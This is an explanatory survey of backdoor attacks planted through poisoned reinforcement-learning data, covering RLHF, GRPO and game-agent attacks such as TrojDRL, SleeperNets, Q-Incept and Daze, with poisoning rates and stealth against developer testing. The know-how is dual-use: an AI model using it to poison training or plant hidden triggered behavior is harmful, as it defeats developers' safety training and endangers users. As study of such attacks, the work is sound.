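# Planting backdoors in language models through poisoned reinforcement-learning data

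## What a backdoor is and which reinforcement-learning data can carry one

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behavior, planted during training, that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a pattern, or a situation such as a certain kind of task. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning, which means writing or altering part of the developer's training data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a typical case in which a fine-tuned model makes preset predictions whenever the input contains a chosen phrase.

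Much of the research on these attacks concerns supervised training, where a model imitates examples written by others. Developers now do a large part of their training by reinforcement learning instead. The model writes its own responses, the responses are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of this as having become the standard recipe for reasoning models. Reinforcement learning also uses data, some of it from outsiders. Whether that data can carry a backdoor, and how much of it an attacker would need, depends on how each kind of training uses it.

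### What counts as a backdoor, and how researchers measure one

A poisoned sample is a training item that an attacker has written or altered. The poisoning rate is the share of such items among all training samples. Two hundred poisoned samples make a rate of 2% in a set of 10,000 but 0.2% in a set of 100,000, so the count and the rate can give quite different impressions of the same attack.

The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the planted behavior appears, with the trigger present if there is one. It means little without a baseline. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) got harmful output on 12.1% of triggered prompts from a 3-billion-parameter model before any poisoned training. Comparing percentages across papers also requires care because researchers don't all measure the same thing. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) reports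 the length of the model's responses under this name for one of its attacks. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) tests the final model by scoring how harmful its responses are, rather than by counting successes.

A behavior that a trigger reliably produces is a backdoor only if it is also absent without the trigger. The attacker wants this too, since a model that misbehaves without the trigger will not pass its developer's tests. Rando and Tramèr studied a universal jailbreak backdoor, whose trigger makes a safety-trained model comply with any harmful request. They list safe behavior without the trigger as one of the attacker's two goals.

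An always-on behavior is a planted behavior that appears without any trigger. Blagoev and colleagues taught models to open their reasoning on math problems with an irrelevant phrase. Nothing in the problem has to trigger the phrase, so this is poisoning but not a backdoor in the strict sense. Another of their attacks is closer to a backdoor because it taught models a false sum for two and two, which can only show up in problems that call for that sum. Ordinary testing will find an always-on behavior if it is frequent and recognizable, but a tester who does not know a backdoor's trigger may never see the backdoored behavior.

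### How training uses its data

Developers start from a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text, and fine-tune it in stages. At every stage the model is a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs. The model generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the formulas below, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before $y_t$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ assigns to $y$ given $x$.

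In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model learns to imitate given responses word by word. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes a software framework for this kind of training, gives the loss as a sum over the tokens of the response:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of each token. Improbable tokens add the most to the loss and change the parameters the most. A planted response that the model would never have written by itself therefore changes the parameters at least as much as an ordinary one, and possibly more.

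Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from judgments instead of model answers. A person reads several responses to a prompt and says which is better, and each such judgment on a pair is a preference label. A separate network, the reward model, then learns to score responses so that its scores agree with the labels. OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) sets out the pairwise loss:

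$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score from the reward model with parameters $\phi$, $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $D$ is the set of comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that set. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between two scores into a probability.

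A poisoned label swaps $y_w$ and $y_l$. Suppose the reward model scores the harmless response 2 points above the harmful one. A correct label then pushes the gap wider with a strength of $1-\sigma(2)$, about 0.12. A swapped label pushes it narrower with a strength of 0.88, about seven times as strong. If the swapped labels always come with a trigger in the prompt, the loss is lowest for a reward model that reverses its ranking when the trigger is present and keeps it otherwise.

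After this, the reinforcement learning proper begins. The policy writes rollouts, complete responses used for training, and the reward model scores them. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm long standard in RLHF, adjusts the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)} \right]$$

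where $P$ is the set of training prompts, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ the policy as SFT left it, and $\beta$ a number that sets the weight of the second term. That term is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie. It holds the policy near its starting point and so bears directly on rare behavior. Lifting a response from a probability of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2 costs $\beta \ln 500$, about $6.2\beta$, on every rollout that contains it, and the extra reward has to cover the cost. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a shorter route that trains the policy on the preference labels themselves, without a reward model or rollouts.

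Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does away with the reward model. A fixed rule checks each answer, for instance by comparing it with the known solution of a math problem or by running tests on a piece of code. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Both PPO and GRPO work with an advantage, a number for how much better a rollout did than expected. PPO gets its expectation from a second network, typically about as large as the policy. GRPO saves that expense by sampling a group of $G$ rollouts $y_1,\dots,y_G$ for the same prompt and comparing their rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$:

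$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $s_r$ is the standard deviation of those rewards. The advantage $A_i$ then multiplies the update for every token of rollout $i$, in the objective

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(w_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}\right]$$

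in which $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the rollout and $w_{i,t}$ the probability of token $t$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the rollout. The clip function confines that ratio to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ a small number, so that a single update cannot move the policy far. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the divergence from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ again sets its weight. In RLHF the KL penalty comes off the reward; GRPO puts it straight into the objective, and several later versions leave it out.

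### One group of eight rollouts

If one of eight rollouts on a math problem reaches the right answer and earns reward 1 while the other seven earn 0, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The successful rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331, or about +2.65, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.125)/0.331, or about −0.38. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tabulates this case and shows that with $k$ successes among $N$ rollouts the two values reduce to $\sqrt{(N-k)/k}$ and $-\sqrt{k/(N-k)}$. These calculations use the population standard deviation. With the sample standard deviation, which *SPPO* (2026) uses in its derivation, the advantages are about +2.47 and −0.35.

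A success gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer in its group. A lone success gets +3.87 in a group of sixteen and +7.94 in a group of sixty-four, whereas four successes in a group of eight get only +1 each. Wang and colleagues point out that the rollout's content doesn't affect the advantage, so a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question gets the same weight as a worked solution, and that the clip does little to change this because it limits the ratio $w_{i,t}$, not the advantage. Blagoev and colleagues see this as the root of GRPO's vulnerability to poisoning. The same advantage applies to every token in the rollout, so an irrelevant phrase or a harmful passage becomes more likely when it accompanies a right answer.

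A rare success gets the largest advantage per rollout, but its total effect is limited because there are few such rollouts. The positive advantages in a group sum to $\sqrt{k(N-k)}$, which is 2.65 for one success in eight and 4 for four in eight.

If all eight rollouts score alike, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero (implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). The policy then learns nothing from the group, whatever the rollouts contained, although a KL penalty, if the developer has kept one, can still pull it back toward the reference model. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open-source training system that discards these prompts and keeps sampling until the batch holds only groups with both successes and failures.

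### Where an attacker can write

| Data | Who has access | Who writes the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | Annotators; users whose feedback the developer collects | The developer's models |
| Prompts | Dataset publishers, customers, annotators who write their own prompts | The policy |
| Rewards and environments | Suppliers of reference answers, tests and simulated tasks | The policy |
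| Rollouts | Nodes in shared training | The attacker, for the attacker's share |

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and compare responses for InstructGPT. If they had split the work evenly, each would have supplied about 2.5% of the labels. A contractor ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a single ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which suggests that one odd label would have been hard to notice. Rando and Tramèr add that the public could also supply labels if developers automatically feed ratings from their chat products into training.

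Developers can get prompts from their customers or from public datasets. All 31,000 prompts for InstructGPT's PPO stage came from customers of OpenAI's API, and OpenAI accepted no more than 200 from any one user ID, about 0.6% of the set. For RLVR, Guo and colleagues consider a developer who downloads a public dataset that an attacker has uploaded. Each item holds a prompt and a reference answer, and the attack poisons only these items, leaving the checking rule unchanged.

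Whoever supplies the reference answers, the tests or an agent's simulated environment decides what earns a reward, so an attacker in that position can reward a chosen behavior directly. When an agent takes many actions in a row, the environment also provides its observations, so an attacker who supplies the environment could deliver the trigger and the reward together.

Rollouts normally come from the developer's own machines. Blagoev and colleagues studied a setup where independent computers, called nodes, answer prompts and send one another the responses as plain text, which takes far less bandwidth than sending model updates. They cite SAPO, a decentralized variant of GRPO, as a system already in use. A dishonest participant can submit any text, and the other nodes will train on it if its final answer passes the check.

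Access to the preference data alone may not be enough to plant a backdoor in the policy. An annotator who adds a trigger to that data corrupts only the reward model, and the policy will not be trained on the trigger unless it also appears in the prompts for the PPO stage. Rando and Tramèr make what they call a crucial assumption, that the developer uses the same prompts for both stages. That assumption would have been false for InstructGPT, whose labelers wrote some of the reward-model prompts but none of the PPO prompts.

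### Why the attacker has to wait for the model

In SFT, the attacker writes both the prompt and the response, and training makes the model more likely to give that response, however unlikely it was before. Rando and Tramèr cite one such attack that needed only about 100 poisoned examples for a narrow target. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes the responses. The attacker can put a trigger into a prompt or arrange for a certain behavior to score well, but cannot dictate the output unless outsiders supply the rollouts. Even an annotator only chooses between responses that a model has already produced.

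So the attacker must wait until the behavior turns up on its own, and the wait can be long. Let $p$ be the chance that a single rollout shows the rewarded behavior. A group of $G$ rollouts contains both successes and failures, and hence produces a nonzero advantage, with probability

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

as *Learning at the Right Pace* (2026) derives. For a behavior that appears once in a hundred rollouts, a group of eight has about an 8% chance of being useful to the attacker. At once in a thousand the chance falls below 1%. Larger groups help: with 64 rollouts per prompt, the number used for *DeepSeekMath*, the once-in-a-hundred behavior gives a usable group 47% of the time. At $p=0$ no group size helps.

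SFT pushes a model harder toward a response the less probable that response is, whereas reinforcement learning doesn't push the model toward a response until the model produces it. Under GRPO, the push toward an improbable response is then unusually strong. Harmful compliance is therefore a plausible target for a reinforcement-learning backdoor, because safety training appears to make it rare without removing it; Guo and colleagues found that it surfaces when one samples often enough. An arbitrary string of words is a poor target, since the policy would practically never produce it unprompted. Blagoev and colleagues could plant their odd phrase because their attacker wrote the rollouts.

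Researchers disagree about what happens to a rare planted behavior during reinforcement learning, and they hold three views. One is that reinforcement learning dilutes the behavior, because clean data outweighs the poison, the KL penalty discourages large changes, and the policy may seldom produce the behavior at all. The main evidence for this view is Rando and Tramèr's attack on preference labels, in which they corrupted the reward model easily but had much more trouble getting the backdoor into the policy.

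Guo and colleagues conclude from their attack on verifiable rewards that reinforcement learning amplifies the behavior, as the arithmetic for a single success would suggest. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) supports this conclusion with a proof that GRPO raises the probability of success above the reference model's, where success means whatever the checking rule rewards.

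Reinforcement learning can also leave a backdoor in place, mainly when the model already has one from earlier training. If the trigger never occurs in the prompts, and the behavior never occurs without the trigger, then no rollout contains the behavior and no advantage directly raises or lowers its probability. The behavior could change only as a side effect of updates that reward or punish something else.

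## The case from game-playing agents that a tiny dose suffices

Several years before Rando and Tramèr attacked a language model, other researchers planted backdoors in agents that play video games, and later in agents that drive simulated cars or steer robots. These agents also learn by reinforcement learning, usually from scratch. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as the current screen of a game, chooses an action and receives a reward. A poisoned sample is a single step whose observation, action or reward the attacker has altered. The results are the strongest early evidence against the idea that enough clean data will dilute the poison, because the agents still learned the backdoor when clean steps outnumbered poisoned ones by hundreds or thousands to one.

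### Twenty thousand steps out of eighty million

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) presented in *TrojDRL* what they believed to be the first backdoor attacks on the training of such agents. They used six Atari games and an actor-critic algorithm, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates the total reward the agent can expect from each state onward (the state's value). PPO's second network is also a critic.

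The trigger is a small patch of pixels that the attacker adds to a corner of the screen. In the targeted version of the attack, the attacker wants the agent to take one fixed action whenever the patch is present, so they set the reward on a poisoned step to +1 for that action and −1 for any other. The penalty matters as much as the bonus because if every action received a high reward when the patch was present, the critic would learn to assign a high value to any screen with a patch, and no action would have an advantage over the others.

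In the untargeted version, the attacker replaces the agent's action with a random one and gives a reward of +1 regardless of which action was chosen. The agent then learns to act at random when the patch appears, which is enough to lose most games.

Kiourti and colleagues tried the targeted attack with two levels of access. A weak attacker, who has tampered only with the environment, can alter observations and rewards but has to wait for the agent to choose the target action. A strong attacker, such as a company hired to train the agent, can also change the agent's actions, and forces the target action on half of the poisoned steps.

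Targeted attacks worked with 20,000 poisoned steps out of 80 million, a poisoning rate of 0.025%. With the trigger on the screen, the agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time. Untargeted attacks needed more poison: the one on Crazy Climber used 80,000 steps. The damage is easiest to see in Breakout, where the player has to keep a ball in the air with a paddle. Kiourti and colleagues counted the average number of steps before the agent lost a life:

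| Agent | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted attack, strong attacker | 24 | 660 |
| Targeted attack, weak attacker | 26 | 621 |
| Untargeted attack | 20 | 741 |
| No poisoning | 723 | 613 |

About 20 steps pass between one hit of the ball and the next, so a triggered agent typically misses the next ball. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents lasted at least as long as the clean one, though these figures vary too much from game to game for the differences to mean much. A developer who watched only ordinary play would have had no reason to suspect anything. The weak attacker did about as well as the strong one, so the attacker didn't need to control the agent's actions here.

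Clean steps outnumbered poisoned ones by 4,000 to 1 but did not dilute the backdoor, likely because no clean step contained the patch and so none taught the agent a different response to it. The poisoned steps came at regular intervals throughout training, so the experiment did not test whether the backdoor would survive a long stretch of clean training afterwards.

### Rewards that cancel the consequences

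TrojDRL gives the same bonus and the same penalty in every situation. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) uses two small counterexamples to prove that such fixed rewards can fail, however large they are. Both counterexamples depend on the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1. A reward that arrives $k$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, so later rewards count for less.

In one counterexample, an agent that takes the target action receives the attacker's bonus $c$ once. An agent that refuses receives the penalty but survives, and then receives rewards of size $c$ at later steps. By the paper's calculation, refusing is better when the discount factor $\gamma$ exceeds one half. A larger bonus doesn't help because the returns from both choices grow with $c$.

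The other counterexample concerns stealth. Suppose an agent can reach its goal by a short route or a longer one. The longer route has an extra step at which a poisoned observation, and hence a bonus, might appear, so the agent may learn to take the longer route. This happens when $\gamma$ exceeds $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is the poisoning rate. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a common setting, $\beta$ would have to be above 1%. This failure would not occur at TrojDRL's dose of 0.025%, so it is more a limit on heavy poisoning than an argument against small doses.

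SleeperNets, the attack that Rathbun and colleagues built in response, lets the altered reward depend on how well the agent currently expects to do. At a poisoned step the reward becomes

$$r' = \mathbb{1}[a=a^+] - \gamma V(s')$$

where $a$ is the action the agent took, $a^+$ the target action, $s'$ the next state and $V(s')$ the value of that state under the current policy. The first term is 1 if the agent took the target action and 0 otherwise. The worth of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, here $r' + \gamma V(s')$. The two value terms cancel, so the target action is worth 1 and every other action 0, no matter what happens afterwards. The attack also corrects the reward of the preceding step, so that the values of ordinary states stay as they were.

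Rathbun and colleagues derived a guarantee from this. A policy is optimal on the poisoned task only if it always takes the target action when the trigger is present and plays optimally when the trigger is absent. The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally and that the attacker knows the exact values. It describes the policy that training would reach in the limit and does not depend on the size of the poisoning rate, so it gives neither a minimum dose nor the number of steps after which the backdoor appears, which have to come from experiments.

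In practice the attacker, who has access to the training machine, waits until an episode (one complete game or drive) is over and estimates the values by adding up the rewards the agent went on to collect. Rathbun and colleagues tested this on six tasks, including Breakout, a simulated highway and Bitcoin trading, and let the attacker poison between 0.005% and 0.5% of the steps. SleeperNets had an average success rate of 100% on all six. TrojDRL ranged from 57.2% to 99.8%. BadRL, a 2023 attack that concentrates on the states where the target action does the most harm, ranged from 0.2% to 99.3%. The SleeperNets agents kept at least 96.5% of a clean agent's performance.

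The comparison somewhat favors the new attack, SleeperNets, because Rathbun and colleagues ran both rivals in restricted versions, TrojDRL without control over actions and BadRL with a hand-made trigger. They also reported each attack at its best settings, which greatly affect the results. On a car-racing task with the same poisoning budget, SleeperNets succeeded 22% of the time with the value term switched off, 74% at half strength and 100% at full strength. Larger changes to the reward can evidently make up for a small dose.

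The highway task also shows a steep threshold. SleeperNets had a success rate of 1.1% when it poisoned 0.1% of the steps, 95.1% at 0.25%, and 100% at 0.5%. TrojDRL had to poison 2.5% of the steps to exceed a 90% success rate, and at that level the agent's driving score had dropped by 11%.

Rathbun and colleagues mention even lower poisoning rates, 0.001% on Breakout and 0.0006% on Bitcoin trading. They achieved these by adding no poison whenever the backdoor was already working perfectly. An attacker can do this only by testing the agent throughout its training, which someone who only contributes data cannot do.

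### What happens when rewards must look normal

The inventors of SleeperNets acknowledge that its altered rewards can grow without limit and that a developer who looks for outliers may notice them. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) gives a two-choice example. The target action ends the game with no reward, while the alternative gives a reward of 1 at every later step. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, those later rewards are worth 99 in total. To cancel them, SleeperNets has to enter a reward of −99 in a task whose natural rewards lie between 0 and 1. On the Atari game Q*bert, where natural rewards have the same range, TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced rewards as high as +6 and as low as −5.

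Many developers clip or rescale rewards to keep training stable, which can remove most of the attacker's influence. Rathbun and colleagues therefore restricted every attack to rewards within the range that the environment had already produced. They proposed a new attack, Q-Incept, that makes up for the lost influence by falsifying the record of what the agent did. When an action has worked out well, the attacker adds the trigger to the stored observation and replaces the recorded action with the target action. The learning algorithm then credits the target action with a good outcome that a different action produced.

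All of the success rates below are for rewards within the natural range:

| Task | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Robot car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Network defense | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
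| Highway | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Breakout, one of the games in the original TrojDRL experiments, is the easiest of the seven to poison. Rathbun and colleagues suggest this is because a single action seldom matters in Breakout, where the player can often stand still for several steps without penalty. In Frogger, one wrong move can end the game, so it is much harder to make the target action attractive, and the older attacks almost never succeeded.

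Q-Incept avoids the problem of conspicuous rewards, at least on most of these tasks. On Q*bert, its rewards looked like natural ones. But it requires more access, because the attacker must also rewrite actions in the developer's own training records. When Rathbun and colleagues left out the action rewriting on the network-defense task, the attack's success rate stayed below 5%.

Bounding the rewards an attacker can set can also mean that more data must be poisoned. In the highway task, with the same target action, SleeperNets needed to poison 0.5% of the steps for complete success when it could set any reward. Under the bounds, Q-Incept poisoned 10% and succeeded less than two thirds of the time. Rathbun and colleagues attribute this partly to the task's rewards, which are never negative and so leave the attacker no way to punish the agent for ignoring the trigger. The very small doses in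 the earlier papers depended in part on the attacker's freedom to set rewards.

### Poison in the environment itself

*Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) used triggers that can occur naturally in a game, unlike a patch of pixels in the corner of the screen. In one task, an agent must cross a river of lava to reach a goal, and the trigger is a particular arrangement of lava squares. When the agent sees it, only stepping into the lava earns a reward. The trained agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 test episodes without the trigger and walked into the lava in 94 of 100 with it.

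Ashcraft and Karra's work shows that a trigger doesn't have to look out of place, but it isn't evidence that a tiny dose suffices. They rewrote the reward and report that training often succeeded when 10% to 20% of the data contained the trigger. For one version of a boxing game, they ran two triggered copies of the game alongside eight clean ones for 21 million frames, or roughly 4 million triggered frames. They sought a mix that trained reliably rather than the smallest one that would work. Their planted behaviors were also more ambitious than a single fixed action, since the agent had to pursue a different goal for as long as the trigger applied.

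*TrojanTO* (Dai et al., 2025) extended backdoor attacks to trajectory optimization models, which learn from stored trajectories instead of acting during training. An attacker who can edit those trajectories can write both the trigger and the agent's actions. These models are therefore closer to SFT than to training in which an attacker has to wait for the policy to produce the target action.

Attackers can even do without access to the rewards. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, consider a developer who trains a robot in a simulator that someone else has written. The simulator receives the agent's actions and returns the next state, while the developer computes the rewards separately. In their attack, Daze, the simulator sometimes shows the agent a trigger. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulation continues as normal. Otherwise, the simulator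 replaces the agent's actions with random ones for a few steps. Acting at random earns low rewards in almost any task worth training for, so the agent learns to take the target action when it sees the trigger.

Daze worked on 97.6% to 99.9% of triggered observations in four Atari games at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, and on 92.4% to 98.5% in three simulated control tasks at 1%. The poisoning rates count only the steps with a trigger. They leave out the steps on which the simulator substituted random actions, which made up another 2% of the training on one of the control tasks. Rathbun and colleagues also put poisoned policies on real robots. One robot drove into another at a crossing when a foam cross hung in front of its camera, and a different robot spun round and dropped the ball it was carrying. They call these the first such attacks to carry over to real hardware, but their evidence is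 videos and recordings of a few runs rather than a success rate.

A higher poisoning rate did not reliably make Daze more effective. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, raising the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 2% lowered the attack's success rate from 94.1% to 85.8%. Making the random actions last longer helped far more. With the shortest duration, the success rate stayed below about 40% at every poisoning rate, but with the longest, it reached 95.2% at a poisoning rate of 0.25%. As with SleeperNets, a strong enough consequence at each poisoned step reduced the number of poisoned steps the attacker needed.

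### How much of this carries over to language models

A language model's trainer would find a poisoning rate of 0.025% alarming, since it suggests that a handful of bad items could ruin a large dataset. The counts give a different impression:

| Attack and task | Training steps | Poisoning rate | Steps with the trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL, Atari games | 80 million | 0.025% | 20,000 | 99–100% |
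| Daze, Hopper | 2 million | 1% | 20,000 | 94.1% |
| Daze, Frogger | 10 million | 0.3% | 30,000 | 99.9% |
| Daze, Q*bert | 15 million | 0.3% | 45,000 | 99.3% |
| Daze, Pacman | 40 million | 0.3% | 120,000 | 99.4% |

TrojDRL poisoned 0.025% of training steps on the Atari games, a fortieth of Daze's rate on Hopper, but both attacks used 20,000 triggered steps. The percentages are small largely because the training runs were long. OpenAI's PPO stage for InstructGPT had 31,000 prompts, so the same 0.025% would be about eight prompts, and the game experiments give no evidence that eight would be enough.

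The gap is smaller than it looks, however, because under GRPO one poisoned prompt can yield many poisoned rewards. With the 64 rollouts per prompt used for *DeepSeekMath*, an attacker would need about 313 prompts to get 20,000 separately scored rollouts. With eight rollouts per prompt, the attacker would need 2,500. Someone who publishes a dataset could include either number. The conversion is rough because a rollout can have thousands of tokens that share one score, whereas each poisoned step in a game had its own reward.

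Control over the reward is a bigger obstacle. TrojDRL and SleeperNets set the reward directly, and Daze controls what the agent's actions lead to. Annotators and dataset publishers don't have that much control over a language model's training. The attacker in these experiments is most like a supplier of simulated environments for language-model agents.

Even an attacker who could write any reward would gain little from SleeperNets' main technique under GRPO. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so no rollout's advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.65 in magnitude. A reward of −99 among seven zeros therefore has exactly the same effect as a reward of −1. This is more like the bounded-reward setting, in which the older attacks mostly failed and Q-Incept succeeded by rewriting the agent's actions. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to write the rollouts, as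 Blagoev and colleagues' attacker did.

Game agents also come across the target action quickly. Breakout has four actions, so an untrained agent picks each one about a quarter of the time, and even TrojDRL's weak attacker doesn't have to wait long for the target. In Rathbun and colleagues' experiments, agents with a short list of actions generally needed less punishment than agents with a continuous range, probably because they found the target sooner. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more, so it has far more to search through.

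General compliance with harmful requests is easier for a policy to find than any one string, because many different answers count as compliance. How easily the policy finds it depends on how often the model complies before the attack. Guo and colleagues report a rate of 12.1% for a 3-billion-parameter model, which is not far below the 25% that chance gives in Breakout. At that rate, the game results are a reasonable guide to how easily a policy can find the behavior, but for a model that almost never complies, they would make the attack look much easier than it is.

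## The case from preference labels that reinforcement learning dilutes poison

In the game-playing experiments, the attacker controlled the reward or the consequences of the agent's actions. An annotator who labels preferences for a language model has less influence, because the labels train only a reward model, which is then used to train the policy. Rando and Tramèr measured how much this second step dilutes the poison. A few hundred poisoned labels were enough to corrupt the reward model, but the policy changed only when they used about ten times as many.

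### Two hundred labels corrupt the reward model

The attacker in their study is an annotator who both writes prompts and judges the responses, as annotators did when the AI company Anthropic collected its harmlessness data. The attacker asks for something harmful, adds a secret trigger word to the request and labels the more harmful of two responses as the better one.

Rando and Tramèr simulated this on Anthropic's published dataset of about 42,500 conversations, each with a preferred and a rejected response. They chose conversations at random, added the trigger word to the prompts and swapped the two responses. They used the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions (7B and 13B) of LLaMA-2, an open model family from Meta. To make the reward models, they took a copy of each model after SFT, gave it an output layer that produces a single score, and trained it on the labels.

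They then tested the reward models on about 2,200 other conversations, with and without the trigger. The table shows how often each one gave the safe response the higher score:

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned labels | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | about 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
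| 3% | about 1,300 | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | about 2,100 | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

The trigger word had no effect on a clean reward model. After the 7B model was trained on data with 212 poisoned labels, the trigger cut its accuracy from 73.3% to 42.5%, while accuracy without the trigger did not fall. A developer who tested the reward model on ordinary conversations would have seen nothing wrong at any of these poisoning rates. The larger model was no more resistant. Six other triggers, one of them a single token, gave similar results.

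An accuracy of 42.5% is still well short of a full reversal. A 7B reward model that reversed all its rankings when the trigger was present would score about 27%, since it would be wrong wherever the clean model is right. The poisoned model came close to that only at poisoning rates of 4% or 5%. At 0.5%, it preferred the harmful response in 57.5% of triggered pairs, which gives the policy a weak and inconsistent signal. Rando and Tramèr also found that the reward model became more confident in its wrong rankings as the poisoning rate rose.

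### The policy needs about 5%

Rando and Tramèr next used PPO to train policies of both sizes against the poisoned 7B reward models. They tested each policy on 224 prompts, with and without the trigger, and had a clean reward model score the responses. They removed the trigger before scoring, so that any difference in score came from the response.

The trigger did not produce the universal jailbreak at poisoning rates up to 4%. The backdoor appeared in both the 7B and 13B policies at 5% and was stronger at 10%. It also worked on harmful topics that the poisoned prompts had not covered, which SFT on the same poisoned data did not achieve.

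Two changes each made the attack work at 3%. One was to run PPO for a second epoch, or pass through the prompts. The resulting backdoor was weaker than the one at 5%, even though the policy had seen more triggered prompts in total. The other was to poison only conversations about murder. That backdoor worked well on murder but had limited effect on other topics, so it was no longer universal.

The average score on prompts without the trigger held up as the poisoning rate rose. This shows that the poisoned policies stayed harmless without the trigger, but not that they stayed useful. In the sample responses that Rando and Tramèr published, the policies poisoned at 10% answered harmful requests that lacked the trigger with only an ellipsis. An ellipsis can score highly for harmlessness, but a developer who read the responses would notice it.

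Rando and Tramèr suggest that poisoning 5% of the data might be impractical, but that depends on who supplies the labels. If InstructGPT's contractors had split the labeling evenly, 5% of the labels would have been two people's work, and 0.5% would have been a fifth of one person's. Against a small labeling team, dilution that raises the required share from 0.5% to 5% means the attack takes two dishonest annotators instead of one. It is a much bigger obstacle for an attacker who is one of thousands of annotators.

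### Where the poison could be lost

Rando and Tramèr showed that the policy is harder to poison than the reward model, but they did not isolate any of the mechanisms that could explain why. They varied the poisoning rate, model size, trigger, number of epochs and choice of conversations. Training for helpfulness as well as harmlessness made no difference.

The policy may rarely write a harmful response for the reward model to reward. Rando and Tramèr expected more poisoned prompts to help, because each gives the policy another chance to produce one. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, one epoch has only 212 such chances among about 42,500 prompts. They did not report how often their policies complied with triggered requests before PPO, so it is hard to judge how much this rarity mattered.

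Weak rewards and the KL penalty could also combine to suppress the backdoor. The PPO objective has a known best solution, in which the probability of each response grows exponentially with its reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the SFT policy complies with 1% of triggered requests, and the reward model scores every harmful response $\Delta$ points above every harmless one. The odds that the best policy complies are then $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ to 99, so it complies 7% of the time if $\Delta$ is $2\beta$, 36% if it is $4\beta$ and 80% if it is $6\beta$.

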